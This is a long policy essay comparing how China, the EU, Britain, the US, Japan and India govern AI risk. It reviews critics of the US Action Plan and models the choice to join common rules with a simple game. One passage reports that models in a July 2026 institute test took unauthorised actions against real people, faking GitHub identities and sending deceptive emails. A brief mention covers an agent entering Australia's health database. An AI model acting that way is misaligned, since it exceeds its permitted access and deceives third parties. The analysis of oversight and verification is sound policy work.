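China's most detailed official text on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and released a second version a year later. The second version sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that arise when people use it, and wider effects on society. It covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and the danger that models will spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

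The 2024 version warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. In 2025, the committee made preventing loss of control one of the framework's guiding principles. But the framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not break the law.

China's main AI plans are less direct. The 2017 plan called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI and for research into civil and criminal liability, and it listed "robot alienation" among the problems that countries should study together. The "AI Plus" guidelines of 2025 warned about discrimination, false answers and models that nobody can explain, and called for systems to monitor risks, give early warnings and respond to emergencies. They did not name loss of control. Chinese officials have considered that possibility more seriously than the plans suggest.

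China's binding rules mostly concern the content that AI services produce. Under the 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The official tests focus on checking a chatbot's output for problems such as material that threatens the state's authority or discriminates against a group. The company must also stop and report illegal content, and the authorities can suspend a service in serious cases. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside the company does not need the security assessment, even though a loss of control could begin there.

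### The EU's law and Britain's institute

In the EU, the AI Act sets out the duties, and the Commission's AI Office enforces them for general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold.

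The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble names chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and problems of human control as examples of such risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that follow it report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure within two days, and one that seriously harms someone's health within 15 days.

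Developers test their own models, and the European Commission does not approve them before release. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, carry out its own evaluations, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not depend on the AI Act's delayed rules for high-risk systems.

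The EU covers liability for AI in a separate law, the revised product liability directive. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for them to prove the defect, a court can presume it.

Britain has assigned its work on AI risk to an institute rather than legislating. The AI Security Institute studies cyber and biological misuse as well as loss of control, and it tests frontier models with the developers' consent. It cannot demand access to a model or block its release. Britain's conditions for stopping development come from the 2024 Seoul summit, where Britain and South Korea persuaded 16 companies to promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold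 that each company sets for itself.

The institute's work also shows that testing can be dangerous. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access during cybersecurity tests and switched off some of their safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring. NIST has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

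### What the institutes can do

| Institute | Founded | Can it make a developer cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | No |
| US: CAISSI | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | No |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | No |
| EU: AI Office | 2024 | Yes, under the AI Act |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies | 2025 | No; regulators have separate powers |
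| India: AI Safety Institute, a network of research bodies | 2025 | No |

Japan's AI Safety Institute writes guides to testing AI, and the country's AI law lets the government investigate and advise on cases in which AI has harmed people's rights. The warning about loss of control comes from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists models that copy themselves among the risks to test for.

In March 2024, India's technology ministry took a stricter approach, telling platforms to get permission before releasing insufficiently tested AI models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later. In its 2025 guidelines, the government names loss of control as a risk, proposes a national database of AI incidents and suggests that liability should depend on a company's role and how careful it was. The only firm duty dates from 2022, when India began requiring organisations to report cyberattacks on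 AI systems within six hours. That duty does not necessarily cover unintended behaviour by a model that had not been attacked.

Several of the institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its name originally referred to AI safety institutes, but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Members compare testing methods, and the American and British institutes have tested models together. This work could give future inspectors reliable methods, but the network does not check whether governments keep their promises.

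### Danger from a rival's AI and danger from AI itself

The White House's Action Plan often treats the same ability as a risk for different reasons, depending on who has it. American frontier models matter partly because they are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". The testing centre is to check Chinese models for hidden backdoors, censorship and Communist Party talking points. It has followed this instruction closely, publishing evaluations of several models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. The passage on interpretability, by contrast, concerns a weakness in every frontier model, wherever its developer is based.

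Executive Order 14409 is mainly about attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The accord, less than four months later, focuses more on what models do on their own.

The US government also sees limits set by its AI suppliers as a threat to its freedom of action, though the companies may regard them as safeguards. Tanner and colleagues report that in a national security memorandum three days after the order, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

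Chinese officials mainly describe the danger from rivals as losing access to foreign supplies. The first version of the safety framework listed foreign export restrictions as a risk to the AI supply chain, alongside technical failures of AI. The EU treats supply and safety separately. Its plans for European data centres are partly a response to dependence on foreign suppliers, but the AI Act applies the same safety duties to models wherever they are developed.

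Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the institute kept its research on loss of control. In November 2026, Burnham put human control first among the four guardrails he wants the G20 to accept, so he was asking other governments to address a danger that could come from any country's AI, including an ally's.

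## What do commentators say the strategies leave out on risk, and are they right?

America's AI Action Plan pleasantly surprised many people who worry about dangerous AI. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow, heard this repeatedly at several AI happy hours around Congress in the days after its release. *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* (Frazier, 2025) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling the plan "cautiously promising". Civil-rights groups and unions were much more hostile.

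Most commentary on national AI strategies is about the American plan. Writers on China's plan have mostly asked who would gain control, while critics of the British and Canadian plans have focused mostly on everyday harms.

### What the critics liked

Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomed the planned centre for sharing information about AI threats. His colleague Oliver Guest liked the instruction to monitor foreign AI projects, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many policymakers. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) praised the tests for weapons risks and the research on interpretability and control. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric" in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*.

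Just Security, a law and policy journal, observed that the White House avoids the word "safety" in the plan but covers misuse, evaluations and control. A search for the word would therefore understate the plan's coverage of risk.

Some of this praise reflects low expectations. Vice President J.D. Vance had spent months attacking European safety rules, so commentators welcomed almost any attention to risk. Such praise shows that the plan was better than they had feared, but not that it was good enough.

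### Is loss of control missing?

Guest and O'Brien argued that the White House was so focused on racing China that it played down a "possible shared competitor", powerful AI systems outside any human's control. They suggested that the United States and China agree to keep features that make current models easier to control. For example, many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which overseers can check for signs of trouble. A developer might get better results from a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, but overseers could no longer check its reasoning.

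Pethokoukis (2025), a supporter of the plan, made a similar complaint in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*. He agreed with the White House that comprehensive regulation was a mistake, but found the plan "conspicuously silent" on AI that could outthink its creators and act against their wishes. He wanted the government to consider closer oversight of data centres and rigorous tests of whether models do what people intend.

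The White House plan funds research on interpretability and control. The stated purpose of this research is military, but the results would also help with a model that resisted its operators. Commentators therefore go too far if they mean that the White House ignored the problem, but they are right that the plan contains no instructions for what officials should do if a model could not be controlled.

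This criticism fits some other governments less well. EU law imposes duties that cover loss of control, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies it. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?* lists the institute's name change, from "Safety" to "Security", as a sign that countries are turning away from AI safety. The name change is weak evidence of that, because the institute continued its research on loss of control.

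No one seems to have published a count of how many national strategies mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. Faveri and Bhasin counted the strategies that include ethical AI and those that include national security, but a government can include either without considering whether people might lose control of AI.

Any count would also depend heavily on which documents it included. Official texts of the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan and India all mention the risk of losing control of AI if guidelines, codes and laws are included, but a count limited to documents called strategies would miss India's and Japan's warnings.

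### Testing that is voluntary and secret

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials classified the tests and thresholds in the US government's voluntary framework for frontier models. The framework itself was unclassified, but they did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the review framework to be published. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan a release around a government review of up to 30 days, while a start-up that has not cannot easily tell whether its model is covered or what a review would involve.

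Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the documents, as Hale reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The pages showed little beyond the names of two officials involved, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that a White House office later declined to produce key documents.

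Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer on the case, calls this secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework corruptly, but her point is that outsiders could not tell if they did.

The critics are right that the government should disclose the procedure, but wrong about the test questions, which it has good reason to keep secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and a hacker could learn which abilities worry officials most. Officials could keep the questions secret and still publish who is covered, who sees the results and how a company can challenge a decision. They have already let three companies read a draft.

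Marcus goes too far in describing the framework as a way to decide which models companies can release. The framework is based on Executive Order 14409, which gives officials no power to delay a release. Still, the government had used export controls to stop Anthropic's models that June, so a company might hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has managed voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. However, a careless developer can decline to take part, and the same weakness exists in Britain, Japan and India.

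### Companies that judge their own systems

Oscar Delaney of IAPS found the American plan much firmer about watching foreign AI developers than about transparency from domestic ones. Domestic transparency matters because a company may use its most capable models only internally. Delaney recommended legal protection for employees who report dangers. Anthropic also wanted transparency standards for developers, according to Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025), even though it would have to comply with them.

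Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* argues that the plan's own goals require independent checks on AI. More than a year later, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* (2026) summarised a report that made the point more harshly, arguing that American leadership in AI will depend on assurances from the companies that build advanced systems until the government can assess those systems itself.

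Supporters of the administration reply that companies will not just evaluate themselves. AEI's *A Deep Dive into the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, a summary of a panel at a free-market think tank, compares the plan's approach to a financial audit, with frequent and independent evaluation. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the White House's AI task force, believes that outside audits and reports to company boards can work as well as traditional oversight because of securities law. If an auditor warned the board about a dangerous model and the company told investors there was no problem, the investors could sue, so directors would have a strong reason to act on the warning.

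This is a serious argument, but the September 2026 accord lacks the legal backing that financial audits have. In the United States, the law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and a regulator inspects the auditors. Securities law also protects investors from misleading statements, not the public from dangerous products, so a company that honestly disclosed a serious danger could satisfy its investors' lawyers and still release the model.

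The criticism is right about the United States and partly right about Britain, whose institute needs developers' consent to evaluate their models. It is least accurate about the EU, where the European Commission can run its own evaluations.

Evaluators also need some distance from politicians. The American testing centre's informal reporting to the White House has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News. A White House that wants American companies to win the AI race may not welcome a bad test result for one of their models.

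### Who would run an emergency?

Christopher Covino of IAPS called the plan's measures on AI incidents "a strong start" but saw nothing in the plan for coordinating agencies in a major crisis. He proposed a standing arrangement like the one the US government uses for large cyberattacks, which brings the relevant agencies and companies into one group.

Suppose an AI agent disrupted banks and hospitals on the same day. Financial and health regulators would each deal with their own sector, and cybersecurity officials would advise both. The plan does not make clear who would decide whether to ask the developer to shut the agent down, even if other hospitals depended on it.

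Covino's colleague Cara Labrador added that the government would need outside experts immediately, but hiring and security clearance can take months. Labrador suggested a reserve of AI specialists who already have clearance.

The United States does have an emergency plan, and it has done more on this than the EU, Japan or India. But critics are right that nobody is clearly in charge.

### Discrimination, jobs and children

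Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a US civil-rights coalition, argued that AI is not innovative if it leads to worse health care or turns qualified people away from jobs. The coalition wanted regular audits and a ban on discriminatory algorithms. Its statement also accused the White House of recommending the removal of "any federal safeguards" against discrimination, which is an exaggeration. The White House told the standards agency NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk, but that guidance is voluntary and civil-rights laws still apply.

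Cody Venzke of the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, argued more carefully that the change could discourage developers from checking for unfair results. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) added that researchers can measure bias in AI and that ignoring it would make people less willing to use the technology. This objection should matter to an administration that wants AI to be widely used.

Pethokoukis replied that existing law might deal with bias better than new AI rules. It can in some cases, since it provides a remedy against an employer that discriminates, whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. But it does little to uncover discrimination, because an applicant who gets a one-line rejection has little reason to suspect the software. An audit of thousands of decisions could reveal a pattern that no single applicant would see.

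The White House also wants federal agencies to buy only AI systems free from "top-down ideological bias". Venzke warned that this could restrict AI output about race, gender or climate. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* includes a similar objection that such decisions are not for the government to make.

On jobs, the critics are right that the plan leaves out workers' rights, but it does not ignore workers. Frazier lists measures in the plan to retrain people who lose their jobs and to study how AI changes demand for labour. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Plan Ditches Worker Protections, Keeps Training Focus* (2025) cites lawyers who found nothing in it on pay or discrimination at work. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, rejected a "false choice" between competitiveness and workers' rights, according to Axios' *15 million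 workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025).

The US Department of Labor's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* argues that the greatest challenge will probably be the speed of change rather than job loss. This is still uncertain, since the UN's scientific panel cited studies with conflicting findings. Even the AEI panel heard a warning about a coming labour shock, with jobs held by women especially at risk. If the department is wrong, retraining alone will not be enough.

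More than 90 labour, consumer and other groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" before the president had published his agenda. The announcement, published by AI Now Institute, said he would reveal it "over the coming days". The groups were objecting to the influence of technology companies and to what they expected the agenda to contain.

The 2025 plan gives little space to harm to children, mainly mentioning a new law against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. In December 2025, Trump said his proposal to override state AI laws should spare those on child safety. The criticism that the plan leaves out harm to children was fair in July 2025 but is weaker now.

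When Britain published its plan in January 2025, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, asked the government to look beyond a small set of extreme risks and explain how it would handle wider harms. Her criticism was almost the opposite of the IAPS complaint about Washington. It was fair, because Britain had an institute for extreme risks but no AI law for everyday ones. Critics of Canada's 2026 strategy also wanted more detail on laws against AI harms.

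The main risk China's strategy leaves out is harm by the state itself. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, Iria Puyosa expects Beijing's emphasis on development to appeal to poorer countries. But she notes that African and Latin American digital rights groups often criticise data rules influenced by China's because they make surveillance easier. China's rules against discriminatory AI output do not protect anyone from a government that uses AI to watch its critics.

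### No path to agreement with rivals

The Just Security article on "dueling strategies" credits China with proposing a widely recognised framework for AI safety and joint standards for energy and water efficiency. It still concludes that neither the American nor the Chinese plan of July 2025 contains a credible way to bridge the two countries' differences.

Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council was more hopeful. He saw overlapping interests in wider access to AI, better data and modern power grids, and suggested that the two governments could share datasets on subjects such as public health. Sharing health data would be useful, but it would not make frontier models safer. Guest and O'Brien's proposal addresses that problem more directly, though it would need a way to check that companies on both sides kept their models' reasoning readable.

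Just Security's criticism was right about both texts. China named more forums than the United States did, but forums won't lead to agreement unless governments bring proposals that their rivals could accept and verify.

### Is it fair to expect all this from a strategy?

Pethokoukis praised the White House for being honest that its plan was about competitiveness. A strategy is not a law, and *The New US AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity*, from the National Taxpayers Union, accepts that an action plan may be the wrong place for detailed implementation. But it argues that this one lacked even basic design principles, and that the United States had no broader regulatory framework to supply them. The criticism is notable because the group normally campaigns for smaller government.

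A similar defence is that other documents contain the duties. This is a good defence for the EU, which has the AI Act, and partly holds for China, but it is weak for the United States, where states had passed many of the AI laws and the White House wanted to weaken them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* defends limits on AI funding for states with hostile rules as a reasonable way to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Labrador agreed that a patchwork would be bad but wanted Congress to pass federal safeguards instead of leaving a gap.

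Kupor argues against any fixed rules because AI changes so fast that a law could soon be out of date. This is a good argument against writing a particular test into law, but a poor one against requiring companies to report serious accidents, since that duty does not depend on how the technology works.

Defenders can also point out that some of the work is secret. Governments may well have plans for responding to an AI attack that they would be foolish to publish. But outsiders cannot give governments credit for secret work, and governments could still release basic facts, such as how many models they have tested and whether any developer changed a release as a result.

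Naming a risk is also different from managing it, which is a reason for caution about both the praise and the criticism. The American plan has 90 recommendations, but Frazier doubted that agencies such as NIST had the staff for their new tasks, and noted that the House of Representatives was proposing to cut the Commerce Department's budget by 2.5%. IAPS counted 17 mentions of the department's testing centre in the plan, but the centre had no basis in law.

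### The opposite complaint

The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios thinks international forums dwell too much on fear. Pethokoukis wants more attention to superintelligence, but he also prefers to push technology forward and deal with real harms as they emerge.

This approach suits harms that a government can notice and reverse. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the company can correct it and compensate the user. The approach is much less suited to biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, because the first serious case could be irreversible.

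Most governments' strategies promise leadership, growth and better public services, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention risk. The complaint that fear dominates is more justified for the Security Council's meeting in September 2026, which was mainly about danger, although the Council's job is to consider threats to peace and security.

Frazier also gives people who want rapid progress a reason to care about safety. He warns that support for AI could collapse after a visible failure, as optimism about nuclear power gave way to anxiety after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Kratsios also blames fear for the decline of nuclear power. If they are right, preventing an accident would do more to sustain support for AI than avoiding meetings that dwell on its risks.

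### What later policy answered

American policy has changed a good deal since commentators first reacted to the plan. The table compares the main criticisms from 2025 with what the federal government had done by early December 2026.

| Criticism in 2025 | Later federal policy | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| The first executive orders promoted growth but not security | An order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of models' hacking abilities | Partly; it has no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control |
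| The plan played down AI outside human control | Six companies promised in September 2026 to prevent unintended hacking | Partly; the promise is voluntary |
| Developers disclose too little | The same companies accepted outside auditors who report to their boards | Partly; the public need not see the reports |
| The testing centre needs secure resources | It was still tiny and had no permanent leader in November 2026 | No |
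| Nobody is clearly in charge of a major AI emergency | The order and the accord deal mainly with testing and company controls | No |
| There are no shared guardrails with China | The two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Partly; they have published no rules |
| Protection against discrimination and for workers is weak | The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws | No |

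The government has moved furthest on hacking, where AI companies had embarrassing public incidents. Discrimination by a hiring tool rarely causes that kind of alarm, because the harm is spread over many people who may never learn of it.

Civil-rights groups and unions have therefore tried other routes. In August 2026, The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) welcomed some action in Congress on AI and privacy but called a set of Senate bills a missed opportunity. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that unions are negotiating safeguards into their contracts.

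They also have an ally among people who worry about catastrophic risk. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, best known for its warnings about advanced AI, among the groups that signed a letter on workers' rights.

The White House task force has 120 days to finish its work, which should take it into early 2027. According to Curi, its members disagree. David Sacks, one of the Action Plan's three authors according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, is wary of new regulation, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged some oversight. Kupor said the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. If so, the agencies that already handle employment and lending could take up some of the complaints about discrimination, provided the president gives them the authority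 and staff.

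## Is a government better off inside or outside common rules for AI?

Commentators who want the United States and China to agree on AI safeguards still have to explain why either government should accept limits that the other might ignore. A simple two-country game shows when accepting them makes sense. The numbers in it are invented and only illustrate the reasoning.

### A game with two countries

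Suppose two countries each decide whether to accept common tests for their most capable AI models, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better for the country that gets them.

| | B accepts the tests | B stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts the tests | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A stays outside | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If two countries both accept common rules for AI, both are safer and neither falls behind. If only one accepts, it delays its own companies and still faces danger from the other's untested models. The country that stays out gains a lead but faces more risk than if both had accepted.

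Let p be the chance that the other country accepts. Accepting is then worth 4p on average, and staying outside is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Accepting pays when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), that is, p ≥ 2/3.

A government that sees a 60% chance of the other accepting common rules expects a payoff of 2.4 from accepting and 2.6 from staying outside, so it stays outside. If the other government reasons the same way, each gets 2, though each would have got 4 if both had accepted. Neither would gain by staying outside if the other accepted, so they miss the better outcome only because they don't trust each other enough.

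Suppose the lead is more valuable, so that staying outside alone is worth 5. Staying outside is then better whatever the other country does (5 against 4 if the other joins, 2 against 0 if it doesn't). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country would stay outside even if it trusted the other to join. A penalty of 2 on a country that stays outside alone, such as tariffs or a loss of access to chips, reduces the 5 to 3 and restores the first case.

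A penalty works only if others notice the offence, and a country might sign up and then secretly skip the tests. If others catch it half the time, a penalty of 2 lowers its payoff by only 1 on average, so the penalty would have to be 4 to have the same effect. Quick detection also protects a country that keeps its word, because it can drop the rules before it falls far behind. If that raises the value of accepting alone from 0 to 1 in the first case, accepting is worthwhile once p reaches 1/2.

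The game leaves out differences in power. Most countries have no frontier developer to slow down. If accepting the rules alone is worth 2 to such a country, the same as when both stay outside, accepting is the better choice however unlikely the other country is to join. This may be one reason the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call are mostly ones with no leading AI company.

It also has only two players. Suppose the rules work only if four other countries all accept, and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting. The chance that all four accept is about 66%, slightly less than the two-thirds needed.

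The game also leaves out companies, which can evade a test their government has accepted, and it leaves out mistakes about the danger. An official who thinks the danger is a hoax would put very different numbers in the table from one who fears losing control of AI.

### When restraint is in a country's own interest

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies a more detailed version of this game to a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Each country gets 3 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, the paper lowers each country's payoff from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time to prevent catastrophes. Even with that change, each country does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0).

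The paper's next and more important argument is that a small lead may not give a country a decisive military or political advantage, because a rival with slightly weaker AI could still defend itself. If this lowers the value of racing alone below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a problem of trust.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for a moratorium on superintelligence, a much stricter rule than common tests. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If governments consider the catastrophe bad enough, each serves its own interests best by pausing. The temptation to race is strongest when two countries are nearly level. When one is clearly ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up.

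Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. The paper's conclusion also depends heavily on how governments rate the danger, and its evidence that concern is rising comes largely from experts and opinion polls, which are little guide to what officials in Washington or Beijing believe.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies instead of two countries, though they think the results may also apply to the United States and China. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. When it is high, the leader holds back until safety research catches up, without any government telling it to. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself, so each company's expectations of the other matter.

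They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide a new model for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A rule requiring developers to disclose their most capable internal models could therefore reduce the pressure to race, even if it imposed no other limits.

### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They use "automated AI development" to mean AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it.

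The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone did, rather than pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). No company can risk going first, for much the same reason that a country in the game won't accept the tests alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also describes obstacles to a slowdown, including fear of China and the roughly 40% of the stock market that depends on optimism about AI.

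The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 names a day after publication. He cites rough estimates that 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. The letter is therefore strong evidence of concern among senior researchers but weak evidence of what most employees think.

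People disagreed about whether the letter went far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused it of playing down the danger. Others suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. That risk is a good reason to keep companies from writing the rules alone, but a weaker objection to funding verification research, which smaller firms and governments could also use.

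The letter also asks for less than the global authority over AI that the US government rejects. American and Chinese experts could develop monitoring methods without creating such an authority. Dean Ball, who signed the letter as an OpenAI employee, said that the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

### The case for joining

A government that stays outside common rules is still exposed to the harm those rules are meant to prevent. Australia had no say over the safeguards on the OpenAI agent that got into its health database. Joining common rules could have given Australia a right to early warning, though it would not have guaranteed better safeguards.

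Common rules also produce evidence about serious incidents. These are still rare enough that any one country sees only a few, and a pattern may become visible only when several countries compare reports. Countries can benefit without trusting each other much, because they still learn from the other reports even if one member hides its own.

The argument about cutting corners is less certain. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that all competitors must pass could ease that pressure. But if an important rival stays outside, companies inside may feel more pressure than before, because they have to make up the time they spend on testing.

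### The case for staying outside

International bodies are slow. ISO and IEC took 38 months to develop their AI management standard. At the pace the UN's scientific panel cites, the length of software tasks AI can complete would double five to nine times in that period. Exact tests in an agreement would soon be out of date, so the agreement would have to let experts update them.

A government may also reasonably fear that rivals will capture the body, but staying outside helps little if its companies still have to follow the body's rules to sell in member countries.

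The strongest objection to common rules is unequal compliance. American journalists, courts and employees often expose what companies do, whereas a Chinese employee who reported a secret project would take a much greater risk. An agreement that relied on honest reporting could therefore bind the United States more tightly than China. China could also complain of inequality, because the United States controls exports of the chips Chinese developers need.

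Governments can also adopt common rules too early. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that proving a model stayed below a limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer. A bad test would do more damage if every country adopted it. A common minimum that lets countries add their own tests would reduce this risk.

### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Eisenhower's 1953 proposal, can report violations to the UN Security Council. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries chosen for their nuclear capability, and the General Conference, where every member state has a seat, elects the other 22. An AI body could divide its board seats in a similar way to give the leading AI powers a reason to join without giving them complete control.

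The IAEA also started small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency now has 178 member states. This history suggests that an AI agreement could begin with a few easy checks.

But an earlier and more ambitious plan failed. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works. China would have the same objection to AI rules that froze the American lead.

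The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrains countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs, and inspectors do not check their warheads. Rules for frontier AI would have to restrain the leading countries, which is harder. Private companies also build most AI models, and a stolen model is much easier to copy than stolen uranium.

The agency's record shows the limits of inspection. Iran's secret nuclear programme came to light only in 2002. A 2015 deal limited the programme, but the United States withdrew three years later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes from this that enforcement is hardest when relations between countries are tense, which is also when a government is most tempted to cheat.

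### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air safety and audits how well governments enforce them. Member governments can refuse to let an aircraft land, although ICAO itself cannot ground one. In May 2021, the US aviation authority found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards, so Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023.

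Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a similar system for AI, in which an international body would certify countries whose regulators meet minimum standards. Other countries could then restrict trade with those that fail, including exports of specialised chips. The body would inspect governments instead of companies, so each country would keep its own regulator, which answers part of the American argument for local rules.

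Aviation is the best model for sharing evidence, because investigators publish what they learn from a crash so that airlines everywhere can act on it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also recommends aviation's combination of common standards and continuous oversight. But a crash is hard to hide, while a company may not notice that its AI has done something dangerous. An airline also has to land its planes in other countries to do business there, whereas an AI developer can reach foreign users online or use its best model only inside the company.

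### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, changed the payoffs much as the penalty does in the game, by requiring members to limit trade with countries that stayed outside. According to the World Bank, poorer countries got more time, money and technical help, and members that fell behind got assistance before any punishment. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* also credits commitments that were binding, measurable and tied to dates.

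The treaty also adapted quickly, because its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. An international agreement can therefore move faster than its critics fear.

AI lacks two of the features that helped. Governments could measure how much of each chemical a factory made, but nobody can yet measure a model's danger as precisely. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes, while a country that gave up frontier AI would have no equivalent. The lack of a substitute matters a great deal for a ban but much less for common tests, which let countries keep developing AI.

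### Could anyone check compliance?

Outsiders can run some tests on models that are sold to the public. Checking models that a company uses only internally is much harder, as is checking whether it trained them by the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that known data centres are doing what their owners say and that there are no secret ones.

They describe six ways to gather evidence. Chipmakers could build security features into AI chips. Inspectors could attach devices that record data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these three soon, but their success depends partly on the loyalty of the people hiding a violation. The technical methods could give firmer evidence, though a determined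 government could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

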